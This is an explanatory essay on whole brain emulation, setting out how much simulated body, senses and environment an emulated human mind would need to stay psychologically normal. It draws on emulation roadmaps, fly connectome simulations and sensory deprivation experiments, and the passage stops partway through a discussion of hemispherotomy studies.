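# How much simulated body and environment an emulated human mind would need to stay psychologically normal

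## What is an emulated mind, and why would it need a body?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Researchers would scan the person's brain in fine detail, work out how its cells connect and respond to one another, and build a software model that behaves as that brain would have. Popular writing often calls this "uploading". Nobody has yet emulated a human being. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out the steps and much of the vocabulary that the field still uses. A living brain constantly exchanges signals with a body, so a faithful model of it would need a substitute for that body. Researchers would have to work out, separately from building the brain model, how good the substitute must be for the person to stay sane and remain who they were.

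### Copying the workings and copying the output

In Sandberg and Bostrom's usage, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal chain of causes behind them, at some chosen level of detail. They give the difference a formal shape. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at one moment, I the signals reaching it and O(t) what it puts out. Then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)),

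where f is the rule that carries the brain from one state to the next, and g is the rule that turns a state into output such as speech or movement. A second system simulates the brain if it gives the same output, within some tolerance, from the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain if its own update rule is also f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so even a very good copy would drift away from the original's exact path. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise and the copy does something the original might well have done.

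*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model can pick up the writer's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Lifelike movement is also weak evidence of emulation. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, one team trained a network based on a worm's nervous system to make a virtual fruit fly's body walk.

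The body enters the formula through the input, I. If engineers copied f perfectly but fed the emulation sparse or garbled signals, it would correctly compute what the original brain would have done with those signals. If the original person would have grown confused after a week in a dark and silent room, so would the emulated person. The emulation needs decent input because it copies the brain accurately. The diary model doesn't have this weakness, since nothing in it depends on a heartbeat or a sense of balance.

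Some philosophers make a stronger claim, that a mind arises from the brain's interaction with a body and a world, never from the brain alone. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) grants this and concludes that an emulation would have to reproduce the brain, body and surroundings together, including the timing of the links between them, though the body may be virtual. Sandberg and Bostrom make the weaker working assumption that modelling the brain and some parts of the body is enough for accurate behaviour. Both views require modelling some of the body, but they differ on how much.

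### Three programs and a cup

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the system into three linked programs. The brain emulator runs the model of the brain. The body simulator holds a model of the body, turns the brain's motor signals into movement and sends sensory signals back. The environment simulator tracks the surroundings and calculates what happens when the body acts on them. In a variant, a robot replaces the virtual body and world, and the body simulator only translates between nerve signals and machinery.

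Reaching for a cup takes a signal all the way round:

1. The environment simulator works out the light coming from the cup. Model eyes in the body simulator turn that light into nerve impulses, which go to the brain emulator.
2. The emulated motor cortex, the part of the brain that issues voluntary movement commands, sends impulses down towards the spinal cord.
3. In the spinal cord these impulses reach local connecting cells and the alpha motor neurons. Each alpha motor neuron controls its own set of muscle fibres, as *Linking cortex and contraction* describes.
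4. The body simulator converts the motor neurons' impulses into muscle force, and the force into movement at the shoulder, elbow and fingers.
5. The environment simulator detects that the fingers have met the cup and passes back the contact forces.
6. Model receptors in the skin, muscles and tendons turn touch, stretch and tension into impulses. In a living body, according to *Embodied sensorimotor control*, these climb the spinal cord, pass through the brainstem and the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain) and arrive in the cortex.
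7. The brain emulator updates its state and adjusts the command, and the next round begins.

Signals returning from the body help produce movement. *Temporal dynamics of the sensorimotor convergence underlying voluntary limb movement* reports simultaneous recordings from the motor cortex, sensory nerves and forelimb muscles during reaching and grasping. In the paper's analysis, commands from the cortex accounted for the muscle activity just before a movement. Once the limb was moving, cortical commands and signals from the limb drove the muscles together. If a body simulator took commands from a brain emulator but returned no signals, the emulated mind would therefore lose part of the normal control of its arm, as well as the feeling in it.

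According to *Distinct sensorimotor feedback loops for dynamic and static control*, if the cup slips, the fastest correction runs through the spinal cord and takes 20 to 50 milliseconds, while a more flexible one runs through the cortex and takes 50 to 100. The three programs would also have to exchange signals well within those limits, measured in the emulated person's own time. The virtual fruit fly in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) exchanges signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds, which the company acknowledges may be too slow for some behaviours.

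Small versions of parts of this loop already run on computers. The model in *From the motor cortex to the movement and back again* connects six groups of motor-cortex neurons to a simulated spinal cord with its own reflexes, and connects the cord to an arm with two joints and six muscles that moves in a plane. The model also shows that the border between brain and body is hard to draw, because the spinal cord does some of the controlling. Sandberg and Bostrom point to evidence that the cord also learns, so a scan that stopped at the base of the skull would lose whatever the person's cord had learned. They doubt that this would threaten identity, since people with spinal injuries remain themselves, but the emulated person might spend months relearning how to move.

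### The senses that report on the body

Picking up a cup to drink depends on senses people rarely think about at least as much as on sight and hearing, which dominate most discussion of virtual worlds. Through touch, the person feels the handle against their fingers. Proprioception, the sense of where the limbs are and how they move, relies on receptors in muscles, tendons and joints. It lets the person know how far their elbow has opened even with their eyes shut. The vestibular sense, in the inner ear, detects the pull of gravity and the tilt of the head as the person leans forward. Thirst, which may have prompted the movement, is part of interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. *The Coding Logic of Interoception* includes mechanical, chemical and thermal signals from the organs, blood vessels, bone and body fluids in this category, and links them to emotion, motivation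 and thinking as well as to survival.

These senses make different demands on the software. Touch needs both simulators, because an object has to meet the skin. The body simulator can generate proprioception by itself, from the state of its model muscles. Vestibular signals require a fairly simple calculation of fluid movement and gravity in the inner ear. Interoception differs from the others because much of it never reaches awareness. As Sandberg and Bostrom note, the body also supplies the brain with hormones, nutrients and dissolved gases, and people notice most of these only when they produce something like hunger. If the simulation left some of them out, an emulated person might be unable to say what was missing.

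### Adequate, convincing and psychologically normal

Sandberg and Bostrom use two standards for a simulated body or world. An adequate simulation gives the emulation enough input of the right kind to function and act. A convincing simulation is hard or impossible for the emulated person to distinguish from the original body or from reality. The standards apply separately to body and environment, so a person could have a convincing hand in a crude room.

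Both standards leave out the health of the person's mind. "Adequate" doesn't specify how long the person functions or in what state of mind. "Convincing" concerns what a person can detect, which may differ from what harms them. Someone might notice immediately that the trees are fake and live among them contentedly, while another person finds no flaw in the new body but sinks into apathy because the software left out a hormone whose absence nobody feels directly.

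An emulated person counts here as psychologically normal if their perception, cognition, mood and sense of self stay within the original person's range, and their character and values stay stable. Each of these can be tested. Perception tests can show whether the person judges sizes and distances as before and sees only what is there. Standard tests measure memory, attention and reasoning, while questionnaires and sleep records track mood. Sense of self includes body ownership, the feeling that a body is one's own, and agency, the feeling of causing one's own movements. Character and values can be assessed through personality inventories, the opinions of old friends, and the choices the person makes when faced with the same dilemma months apart.

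An emulation should be judged against the person it was copied from. A gloomy and suspicious man should still be gloomy and suspicious as an emulation, and a sudden sunny temper would be a warning sign. Because people vary from day to day, the standard has to be the person's usual range. Researchers would have to measure that range in advance, since mapping a brain down to its synapses, the contacts between neurons, currently means slicing up a dead one. Stability is harder to define. Living people change their minds and mellow or sour with age, so only change beyond what the same person would have undergone in an ordinary life would count against a simulated body. Since nobody can observe that ordinary life, researchers would have to use how much people in general change over the same span as the comparison.

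The technical literature mostly doesn't go this far. Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of success for an emulation include fitting a social role, having the original's conscious experience and being the same person, but they set these three aside as poorly understood. Zanichelli and colleagues include personality and years-long learning in their scale for rating emulations, but exclude the preservation of personality from their survey.

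### Running, working and staying well

An emulation can succeed in three ways that are easy to confuse. First, the brain model can keep running, which means it continues to produce recognisable brain activity, such as waking and sleeping states. Sandberg and Bostrom think an entry-level emulation could do this without all of the original senses and without a natural-feeling body. Second, the emulated person can be able to work, which means they can do everything that some human job requires. In the most demanding case, colleagues who knew the original person could not tell whether a reply came from that person or from the emulation. Third, the emulated person can stay well, which means they remain psychologically normal, in the sense just given, over months and years.

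Success at one of these is poor evidence of success at the next. Many people do competent work while depressed or feeling cut off from themselves, and their employers do not notice. If an emulation starts up, chats and passes an hour of tests, that is little evidence that it will still be psychologically normal in its second year.

The gap matters most to people who want emulations for their judgement. Sandberg and Bostrom expect copyable brains to have an immense economic impact. Zanichelli and colleagues report a further hope that AI systems built on the brain's architecture would be easier to align with human values. For an emulated worker or researcher, that hope depends on trusting that a particular careful and honest person will remain so after being emulated. If a poor body simulator leaves them numb, irritable or indifferent to other people, they may lose the judgement they were chosen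 for but keep their technical skill. Copying makes the problem worse, since every copy in the same simulated body would be exposed to the same fault.

### Arguing from people who still have bodies

None of this can be checked directly. Zanichelli and colleagues put the largest piece of human brain imaged at synaptic resolution at about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Reviewers had fully corrected the tracing of just 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Lu and colleagues ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, but they wired it from coarse brain imaging and tuned it to match brain scans, so it reproduces no particular person's circuits. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes the newest large project, which also relies on brain imaging. It plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly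 100 people over five years. Such scans cannot pick out single neurons, so a model fitted to them would be a simulation in the sense used above.

The evidence on bodies and worlds therefore comes from living people: volunteers shut away from sensation, patients who have lost some of their bodily senses, and users of virtual-reality headsets. All of them still have a living body. A headset replaces what a person sees and hears, but their heart still beats, their lungs still fill, and gravity still presses them into the chair. A patient who can no longer feel their limbs still gets hungry and still has an inner ear. Such people lose one kind of sensation and rely on the rest. An emulated person would have only the sensations the software supplied, and could lose several kinds at once, including some that no study has managed to switch off in a conscious person. So findings that people cope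 well may overstate how well an emulated person would cope.

Comparing emulations with patients and headset users can also make the prospects for emulation look too bleak. Patients have usually had an illness or injury that did other damage. Headset users can feel sick when the picture moves while their inner ear senses that they are sitting still, but a well-made simulator could avoid this conflict by generating both signals from the same motion. Mistakes in the brain model, however, could cause problems that no patient has. If an emulated person became listless, the cause might be a missing signal from the simulated gut or a badly estimated synapse, and no one could tell which from the listlessness alone.

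## What body and world did the brain emulation roadmaps ask for?

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated sense by sense what a simulated body and world would require. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues recalculated the computing power for the brain model but gave no new figures for the body. The 2008 estimates are in FLOPS, the arithmetic operations a computer carries out per second, and one TFLOPS is a trillion FLOPS. The estimates are for an emulation running at the speed of a living brain. At half that speed, the simulators would need half the computing power.

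| Part of the simulation | 2008 estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Muscles and skeleton | About 100 TFLOPS | A 30-muscle model of the arm, multiplied by 20 |
| Sight | 518 to 1,037 TFLOPS | Lifelike pictures, 30 per second |
| Sound | Up to 16 TFLOPS | Air vibrations in a room 2 × 2 × 2 metres |
| Touch | Updates in the kilohertz range, no TFLOPS figure | Research on simulated touch |
| Balance | "Minuscule" | Simple fluid flow and gravity in the inner ear |
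| Smell and taste | No figure | Models of how odours spread |
| Body chemistry | 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, no TFLOPS figure | Counts of the body's small molecules |
| Convincing world for all the senses | Several hundred TFLOPS | Sandberg and Bostrom's overall judgement |

### Where the numbers came from

The estimate for muscles started from a computer-graphics model of the upper limb, in which 30 muscles press against one another as they move. The model divides the tissue into a million small blocks, and a single processor running a few billion operations per second took 240 seconds to compute one frame. Since the body has about 600 muscles, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied by 20 and got on the order of 100 TFLOPS. The total depends on the frame rate, which they don't give. At 30 frames per second, it would be 144 TFLOPS if the processor ran 1 billion operations per second, and 432 TFLOPS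 if it ran 3 billion. Thirty frames per second is also slow for a body, because it leaves 33 milliseconds between updates, while the fastest reflex correction to a slipping cup can take only 20.

Some body models need much less computing. Sandberg and Bostrom mention one with 200 rigid bones and over 300 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) that ran on an ordinary workstation. They therefore estimate that a realistic moving body would need a computer somewhere between a workstation and a mainframe. The extra computing makes it possible to simulate soft tissue. A model with rigid bones and simple muscles can simulate joint angles and muscle tension, which is enough to supply proprioception, but it can't simulate a chair pressing into flesh. Neither model shows how much of this detail a person needs to feel normal.

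The figure for sight comes from a test McGuigan proposed in *Graphics Turing Test*. A computer passes if people can't tell its interactive images from real ones. The estimate of 518 to 1,037 TFLOPS assumes a rendering method that follows random paths of light around a scene. Sandberg and Bostrom suspected that this estimate was too high, because the software would only have to generate what the retina receives, which is sharp in the centre and coarse towards the edges. But McGuigan's test is easy in one respect, because people only compare images, whereas an emulated person would look at the simulated world all day, from any distance, and would have years to find its faults.

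The total of several hundred TFLOPS for all the senses together depends on those savings, because even the low end of McGuigan's range for sight would use most or all of it. Sandberg and Bostrom also put a physics engine at the core of the environment simulator, to move objects and detect collisions, but give no separate figure for it.

Sound has a similar problem. Solving the equations for vibrating air takes up to 16 TFLOPS in a room of 8 cubic metres, and the computation grows with the volume. At the same rate, a living room of 50 cubic metres would take up to 100 TFLOPS and a concert hall of 10,000 up to 20,000. Sandberg and Bostrom expected shortcuts, such as tracing sound along rays, to reduce this. Objects in the room also have to make sounds. A basic model of a vibrating surface needs about 0.53 billion operations per second for each point on it, so a table with 1,000 points would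 add roughly half a TFLOPS before any shortcuts.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that realistic touch may need recalculating a thousand or more times a second. Soft objects make the calculation harder because they don't yield or spring back in simple proportion to the force. Someone sitting in a chair is touching clothes, chair and floor over a large area of skin, and Sandberg and Bostrom did not estimate how much computation that would take. Balance takes almost no computation, but that doesn't show how badly a person would fare if the signal were wrong.

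Virtual-reality researchers had done no work on smell and taste by 2008, mainly because no device could deliver them. An emulation would avoid that obstacle, since the body simulator could stimulate the model receptors directly. Engineers would still have to choose which odour molecules to include for the nose's 350 or so working types of receptor. Eating might need especially detailed physics, because flavour combines taste and smell with the texture of food. Sandberg and Bostrom would simulate pain from excessive force or heat, but thought pain from inflammation might be unnecessary.

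Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for body chemistry is a count of the metabolome, the small molecules that the body makes and uses. Because most of these change over seconds or longer, they expected a chemical model to be fairly simple compared with the brain model. If the simulation also had to include interactions between proteins, there would be around 650,000 interactions to model. An engineer couldn't learn from a count of compounds which ones affect the brain, or how. Sandberg and Bostrom also report that 150 to 200 receptors still had no known matching molecule in 2003, and that about 50 signalling chemicals probably awaited discovery. A body simulator couldn't supply these missing signals until someone identified them.

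Computing power is no longer the main worry in simulating a body and its environment. Zanichelli and colleagues give the speed of the supercomputer El Capitan as 1.74 exaFLOPS, or 1.74 million TFLOPS. The 2008 total could be a hundred times too low and the simulation would still fit on that machine. The estimates don't establish which signals a person needs or how accurate those signals must be.

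### What the roadmap assumed about the mind

Sandberg and Bostrom argue, mostly in passing, that an early emulation needs only an adequate body and world. They say game engines and online worlds such as Second Life could already provide sight and sound good enough for testing and development. In their view, a convincing world might matter only for the long-term mental health of emulated people and other mammals. They think a person could adapt to a merely adequate world but would probably find it confining or short of stimulation.

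Sandberg and Bostrom present these as guesses, and they are sensible ones, but the evidence behind them is thin. To argue that an emulated mind needs a body in the long run, they cite one experiment, by Zubek and MacNeill (1966), as evidence that sensory or motor deprivation impairs thinking and perception within a few days. They cite nothing for the claim about well-being in an adequate world. They do cite research on how far a simulation can depart from real physics, including a finding that people overlook sizeable changes in the length of objects, but this research measures what people notice rather than what harms them.

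The 1966 study is also a poor match for the situation they describe. A volunteer cut off from most sensation for a week has very little in common with someone who spends years in a world with passable sights and sounds, no smells and a rather numb body. Deprivation experiments can show that people need some input, but not how much they need to stay well.

In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues raised the effects of deprivation as an argument for embodiment, citing the 2008 roadmap. Their report therefore adds no new evidence on this point, since both reports draw on the same experiment.

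### The missing spinal cord

Sandberg and Bostrom's most specific prediction about life in a simulated body is that, if the spinal cord isn't scanned, the emulated person might need months of relearning, measured in their own time. They suggest replacing the missing cord with a generic one, modelled from a single scan and reused for everyone, and waiting for it to adapt to the emulated brain. They expect the simulated body to be practically paralysed during this period, and base their estimate of its length on rehabilitation.

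They offer no data for the comparison, which is loose. Patients in rehabilitation relearn movement with their own damaged spinal cord, while an emulated person would have an undamaged cord modelled on somebody else's, and might learn faster or slower as a result.

They treat the delay mainly as a limit on how useful the emulation would be, but it looks more serious given their own point about deprivation. If a lack of movement and sensation does harm within days, months of paralysis ought to count as a danger to the person's mind. The isolation would be partial, because the nerves that serve the eyes, face and tongue connect to the brain without passing through the spinal cord. The person could still look around, and perhaps speak if the body simulator handled their breathing.

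Scanning the spinal cord as well would avoid most of this problem. The cord contains about 13.5 million neurons, roughly one for every ten thousand in the brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom call the extra work negligible. But this would only help people who had their spinal cord preserved along with their brain. Sandberg and Bostrom add that the retina and the clusters of nerve cells that help run the internal organs could raise a similar concern.

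Research on flies gives some reason to think the cord matters. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* describes wiring where local loops control the moving parts of the body and central brain regions have only a weak influence on them. The researchers inferred this from anatomy and still have to test it experimentally, and flies provide only weak evidence about people.

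### The original body or any working body

Even with the right spinal cord, engineers would have to decide whose body to simulate. Zanichelli and colleagues set out a case for recreating the person's original body. Motor skills depend on a person's limb length, weight distribution and muscle properties, and the brain and spinal cord have adapted to these over a lifetime. A generic body could make those skills useless. The body's chemistry also acts on the brain continuously, so preserving a person's usual temperament and drives may require reproducing their own body's chemistry.

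For the opposing case they draw on McKenzie (2022), in *Embodied Brain*. McKenzie agrees that a brain needs a body and surroundings to work anywhere near its best, but argues that these need not be the original ones. He bases this on a distinction between states, which come and go, and traits, which last. He argues that the brain holds memories and core personality traits, while the rest of the body affects states. People who receive new hearts, livers or even faces apparently keep their memories and character, as do people who lose sensation and movement when their spinal cords are severed. On this view, an adequate substitute body would be enough, as long as it gave the brain working feedback and the brain could adjust to it.

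The evidence supports McKenzie's conclusion about identity better than any conclusion about well-being. He points out that people whose thyroid fails often become depressed or forgetful, and that nobody thinks treatment turns them into someone else. But an emulated person with the equivalent fault in their body simulator would be depressed for as long as the fault remained, and McKenzie acknowledges that a permanent state is hard to distinguish from a trait. He imagines a person who has been irritable when hungry all their life because of a disordered pancreas. A new pancreas might cure the irritability, and he guesses that most people would welcome this. But if an emulated person is judged by how closely they resemble the original, the cure would still be a change in temperament caused by the body.

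Another difficulty is that patients lose or replace one part at a time, while an emulated person would have everything replaced at once. McKenzie raises this objection and concedes that no case answers it. He still considers the uncertainty very low, because the brain lays out its sensory and motor areas in orderly maps. Neighbouring cells in the visual cortex, for example, respond to neighbouring parts of the view. Engineers could use these maps to work out where each new signal belongs. That answers the wiring problem well, but it doesn't address what happens to someone's mood and sense of self when every signal from their body changes on the same day. McKenzie acknowledges that much of his evidence consists of patients' own reports, and that patients have reasons to insist they are still themselves. He says his conclusions come mainly from what neuroscience had already led him to believe.

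The argument for a generic body also depends on the brain model being able to learn. Zanichelli and colleagues state this condition, but both of the human-scale models whose computing needs they estimate leave out the long-term changes in synapses that store new memories. A person emulated to either specification would have great trouble learning to live in an unfamiliar body, so their original body would be a much safer choice.

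### Flies and worms in simulated bodies

Zanichelli and colleagues hope that better simulation tools will let researchers settle the argument by experiment. So far the experiments involve small animals. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) reviews models that connect simulated nervous systems to simulated bodies. These include BAAIWorm, which joins a roundworm's nervous system, body and surroundings in a single loop, and similar models of fish, flies and rodents. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the worm models now reproduce basic behaviours. The simulated bodies are still crude. Wang-Chen and Ramdya note that these bodies often consist of rigid parts without detailed muscles or sense organs, and that modellers often have to treat hard-to-measure properties, such as the strength of the actuators that move the joints, as adjustable.

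Lifelike movement doesn't require a brain model. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fruit fly that walks and flies much like a real one. An artificial neural network trained on recordings of real flies controls it.

The simulated fly that Eon Systems presented in March 2026 uses a brain model with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, taken from a map of a real fly's wiring. Its body has 87 joints. In the company's video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to brush imaginary dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. According to ISPR's *Researchers upload model of fly's brain to Matrix* (2026), Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the first whole-brain emulation to close the loop from perception to action.

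Eon's own technical account is more modest. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and the model reads only a handful of them. Two kinds steer, another sets the walking speed, and a few more start actions such as grooming and feeding. These signals adjust controllers that engineers had already trained to move like a fly. The team chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should turn the body. Signals from the eyes reach the brain model but have so little effect on behaviour that the company calls them "somewhat 'decorative'". There is a loop, but the brain model controls only a small part of it. (Philip Shiu, who worked on the fly and holds equity in Eon, is also one of Zanichelli's co-authors.)

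A fuller map, of a male fly, came out in September 2026. Virtual Fly Brain's *The first complete map of a male fly's entire central nervous system* (2026) explains that it covers the brain, optic lobes and nerve cord (the insect counterpart of the spinal cord) together, whereas earlier maps covered the brain and cord separately. Within days, programmers were using it to play video games. Gizmodo's *Google mapped a fruit fly's brain* (2026) describes a version of the shooting game Doom in which each frame stimulates sensory neurons, neural activity works the controls, and damage to the player activates two dopamine cells as a training signal. Another project uses the map to control Super Mario, who jumps but keeps bumping into walls.

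*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examines how such demonstrations work. Most of those whose source Mineault could find do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of one that plays Beat Saber, a rhythm game, said it had overlearned a single track and made little use of visual input. Other projects train a flexible program on top of the wiring map that could do much the same without the map. Mineault thinks the nerve cord could transform this kind of work, because it gives a brain model a natural route to a virtual body. But the map records how many connections link two neurons and leaves out their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of the cells. Getting an intact loop to work is still a research problem, and in his view nobody has uploaded a fly.

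If somebody did get one to work, it would show that an adequate body can support recognisable behaviour, which is roughly what Sandberg and Bostrom expected of early emulations, but it would reveal very little about well-being. Eon says that its fly largely lacks internal states, learning and hormonal changes, so there is almost nothing for a poor body to damage. The fly can't become apathetic from lack of stimulation, and because trained controllers produce its walking, its gait would look normal even if the brain model were malfunctioning badly.

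A more useful animal experiment would need a brain model with hunger, arousal and learning. Researchers could run it for much of a fly's lifetime in bodies of different quality, and compare it with living flies that had lost the same signals. This might show whether a missing sense gradually changes how the animal sleeps, feeds or explores. But researchers couldn't ask a fly whether its body felt like its own or its surroundings felt real, so evidence on those questions has to come from people.

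## What happens when healthy people are deprived of sensation?

The deprivation experiment that Sandberg and Bostrom cited is part of a large literature. From 1951 to the early 1970s, psychologists in North America, Europe and Japan shut healthy volunteers in dark or featureless rooms for periods of a few minutes to two weeks. Harper (1973), in *Changes in Critical Flicker Frequency During One Week of Binocular Deprivation*, estimated that this research had produced several books and about 1,000 articles. The effects that made the field famous were the least reliable. Some subtler effects were more reliable, and they are more relevant to how much input an emulated person would need.

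### The McGill cubicles

Donald Hebb's group at McGill University in Montreal started this research to understand brainwashing, a public fear during the Korean War, and the lapses of attention in people who watch radar screens for hours. *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (Myers, Murphy and colleagues, 1966) describes the set-up. Volunteers lay on a cot wearing frosted goggles that let in light but no shapes. Cardboard cuffs covered their hands to beyond the fingertips, and they heard only a fan. They could eat when they asked to and leave when they liked. According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, some students lasted six days, while others quit after one, giving up the $20 wage.

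Heron (1957), in *The pathology of boredom*, reported that the group found impaired thinking, childish emotional reactions, disturbed vision, hallucinations and altered brain waves. Zubek (1972), in *Efectos conductuales y fisiologicos de la privacion senso-perceptiva prolongada*, gives more detail. After several days the students did badly at verbal fluency, anagrams and number problems, but could still repeat strings of digits and learn associations. About two thirds saw lights or geometric shapes, and the rest saw whole scenes. When they came out, walls seemed to bend and people seemed to swell and shrink, usually for half an hour but for up to a day after the longest stays. The students also grew more eager for anything to listen to, asking for more of the stock-market reports and children's sermons on offer in the second half of their stay than in the first.

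Other laboratories couldn't reproduce the bending walls reported at McGill. Zubek, who ran a deprivation laboratory at the University of Manitoba, didn't find them even after 14 days of deprivation. He suspected that a peculiar mixture of procedure, personality and motivation had produced them there, and doubted that anyone would ever identify it.

Fewer people reported hallucinations when researchers asked stricter questions. In 1967 Weinstein and colleagues kept 71 people in sensory deprivation for three days, and 74% said they had seen something, even if it was just spots or patterns. Only 23% had seen things they could not control, and only 2% had believed, even at first, that what they saw was real.

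The best-controlled early study came from the US Army. Myers and colleagues showed soldiers a dark, soundproof cubicle and asked who would volunteer to spend four days in it. They randomly assigned 176 of the 401 volunteers to the cubicles and another 176 to ordinary life. The isolated men did worse than the others on complex mental tasks but better on simple ones, including listening for faint changes. They were bored and restless, lost track of time and had trouble telling sleep from waking. Many reported vivid images, but the comparison group reported them just as often and just as vividly after only a short time in the dark, so the images are poor evidence of mental breakdown.

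### Darkness, blank light and lying still

Zubek distinguished between removing sensory input and removing only its pattern. He called the first sensory deprivation, which meant darkness, silence and as little touch as possible. He called the second perceptual deprivation and applied the term to the McGill arrangement, in which the eyes and ears received plenty of stimulation that carried no information. From 1959 his group kept volunteers in a domed chamber under one condition or the other for up to 14 days. The table gives results from week-long stays, including one measure of brain activity, the alpha rhythm. This wave of roughly ten cycles per second over the back of the head slowed during confinement.

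| Condition for one week | What got worse | Slowing of the alpha rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness and silence | Recall and recognition of nonsense syllables | 0.85 cycles per second |
| Blank light and constant noise | Arithmetic, verbal fluency, spatial and abstract reasoning, recognition of figures | 1.21 cycles per second |
| Blank light and noise, with physical exercises | Almost nothing | 0.60 cycles per second |
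| Blank light and noise, with the body held still by day | Depth perception and judgement of objects' size, which milder conditions left intact | More than without immobilisation |
| A furnished room with books, television and visitors | Almost nothing on tests of thinking | About half of that under blank light |

These figures come from separate experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. But the gap between darkness and blank light is large, and Zubek's group used the same battery of thinking tests for both. Meaningless input did more harm than very little input. Adding immobility produced the worst results, even though immobility alone did not affect depth perception or judgement of size. The roadmap's claim is based on one of these immobilisation studies, a 1966 experiment by Zubek and MacNeill. It supports the idea that movement matters, but the later experiments that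 combined immobility with sensory deprivation are more informative because they show that each worsens the effects of the other.

The most useful finding here for anyone designing a simulated body is that a routine of calisthenics removed nearly all of the impairments in thinking and coordination, even though the light stayed unpatterned and the noise constant. Zubek's review doesn't establish why. The exercise may have helped by supplying signals from muscles and joints, by raising arousal, or by giving people something to do.

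Darkness can also be harmful. People in darkness coped with standard tests, which mostly ask for a definite answer. But Suedfeld, Grissom and Vernon asked volunteers to make up as long and elaborate a story as they could about a scene. After one day of sensory deprivation, the stories were at least a third shorter, while a comparison group's stayed the same length. Suedfeld proposed that deprivation harms thinking more when the task is less structured. If so, an emulated person could pass a memory test despite having lost some of their inventiveness.

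Harper and Zubek (1976), in *Changes in critical flicker frequency during prolonged visual deprivation*, kept students in darkness or blank light for a week and found that they could detect flicker, a basic visual ability, as well as students who had only been confined. In Manitoba, people who spent a week in darkness but could hear and touch normally became more sensitive to pressure, smells and pain, and most of the changes lasted for days. An emulated person with a faulty visual system might therefore find the same simulated pain harder to bear.

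After 14 days of blank light and noise, the students could not settle down to study or other activities for an average of three and a half days, and in one case for eight. This is the closest result to the apathy that would worry the people running an emulation. The students whose alpha rhythm had slowed most tended to take longest to recover their motivation (rank correlation 0.67).

### The panic button

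In 1964 Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe tested how much of these effects came from people's expectations. Their volunteers sat for four hours in an ordinary lit room. Beforehand, half of them gave a medical history, signed a release form and learned how to use a panic button. The experimenters told the others that they were a comparison group. The first group showed more of the supposed effects of deprivation, though neither group had been deprived of sensation. Psychologists call cues like the release form and panic button demand characteristics, and almost every deprivation laboratory had many of them.

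A four-hour experiment in a lit room can't explain everything that happened over a week in a dome. Zubek thought expectation might explain many of the strange experiences people reported, but not most of the changes in physiology and test scores. The exercise result supports him. The volunteers who exercised entered the same alarming chamber as everyone else, so expectation should have lowered their scores too, unless they believed that calisthenics would protect them.

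More recent studies are much shorter. Mind Hacks' *Hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) describes an experiment in which Mason and Brady gave participants a panic button and put them in a dark anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs almost all sound. After 15 minutes, participants reported more hallucinations, paranoid thoughts and low mood than they did once normal sensation had returned. Those already prone to hallucinations had the most distorted perceptions.

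In *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation* (Daniel, Lovatt and Mason, 2014), 36 participants spent time in both a secluded office and a dark, silent chamber. Perceptual distortions and loss of pleasure rose slightly in the office and further in the chamber, so seclusion does not explain the whole effect. *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* (Daniel and Mason, 2015), a second study, of 46 people, found that anxiety at the time and proneness to hallucination predicted who would be affected, while suggestibility and a tendency to fantasise did not. This weakens the explanation that participants' expectations cause the effect, but does not rule it out, since an unsuggestible person can still guess what a dark chamber is supposed to do.

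Flotation does not fit easily with the idea that low input is distressing in itself. In the early immersion experiments, naked volunteers wearing blacked-out masks lay in slowly flowing water at 34.5°C and were told not to move. Nobody lasted much beyond eight hours. Therapists now use a similar arrangement to relax people. According to the University of British Columbia, Roderick Borrie, who worked with Suedfeld on such treatments, has used flotation effectively in therapy for chronic pain and stress. Restricted stimulation had a reputation for doing people good by the time Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill (1991) returned to Orne and Scheibe's question in *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues*. But a floater chooses a short session, expects to enjoy it and can climb out. The benefits are evidence about the effects of an hour of low input, and have little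 bearing on what a month of it would do.

### A cortex cut off from everything

Volunteers in a dome keep some sensation, and their whole brain stays connected. Surgery for severe epilepsy in children can isolate part of the brain far more completely. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons disconnect a diseased part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, recorded scalp electrical activity in ten such children while they were awake, before the operation and again between six months and three years after it.

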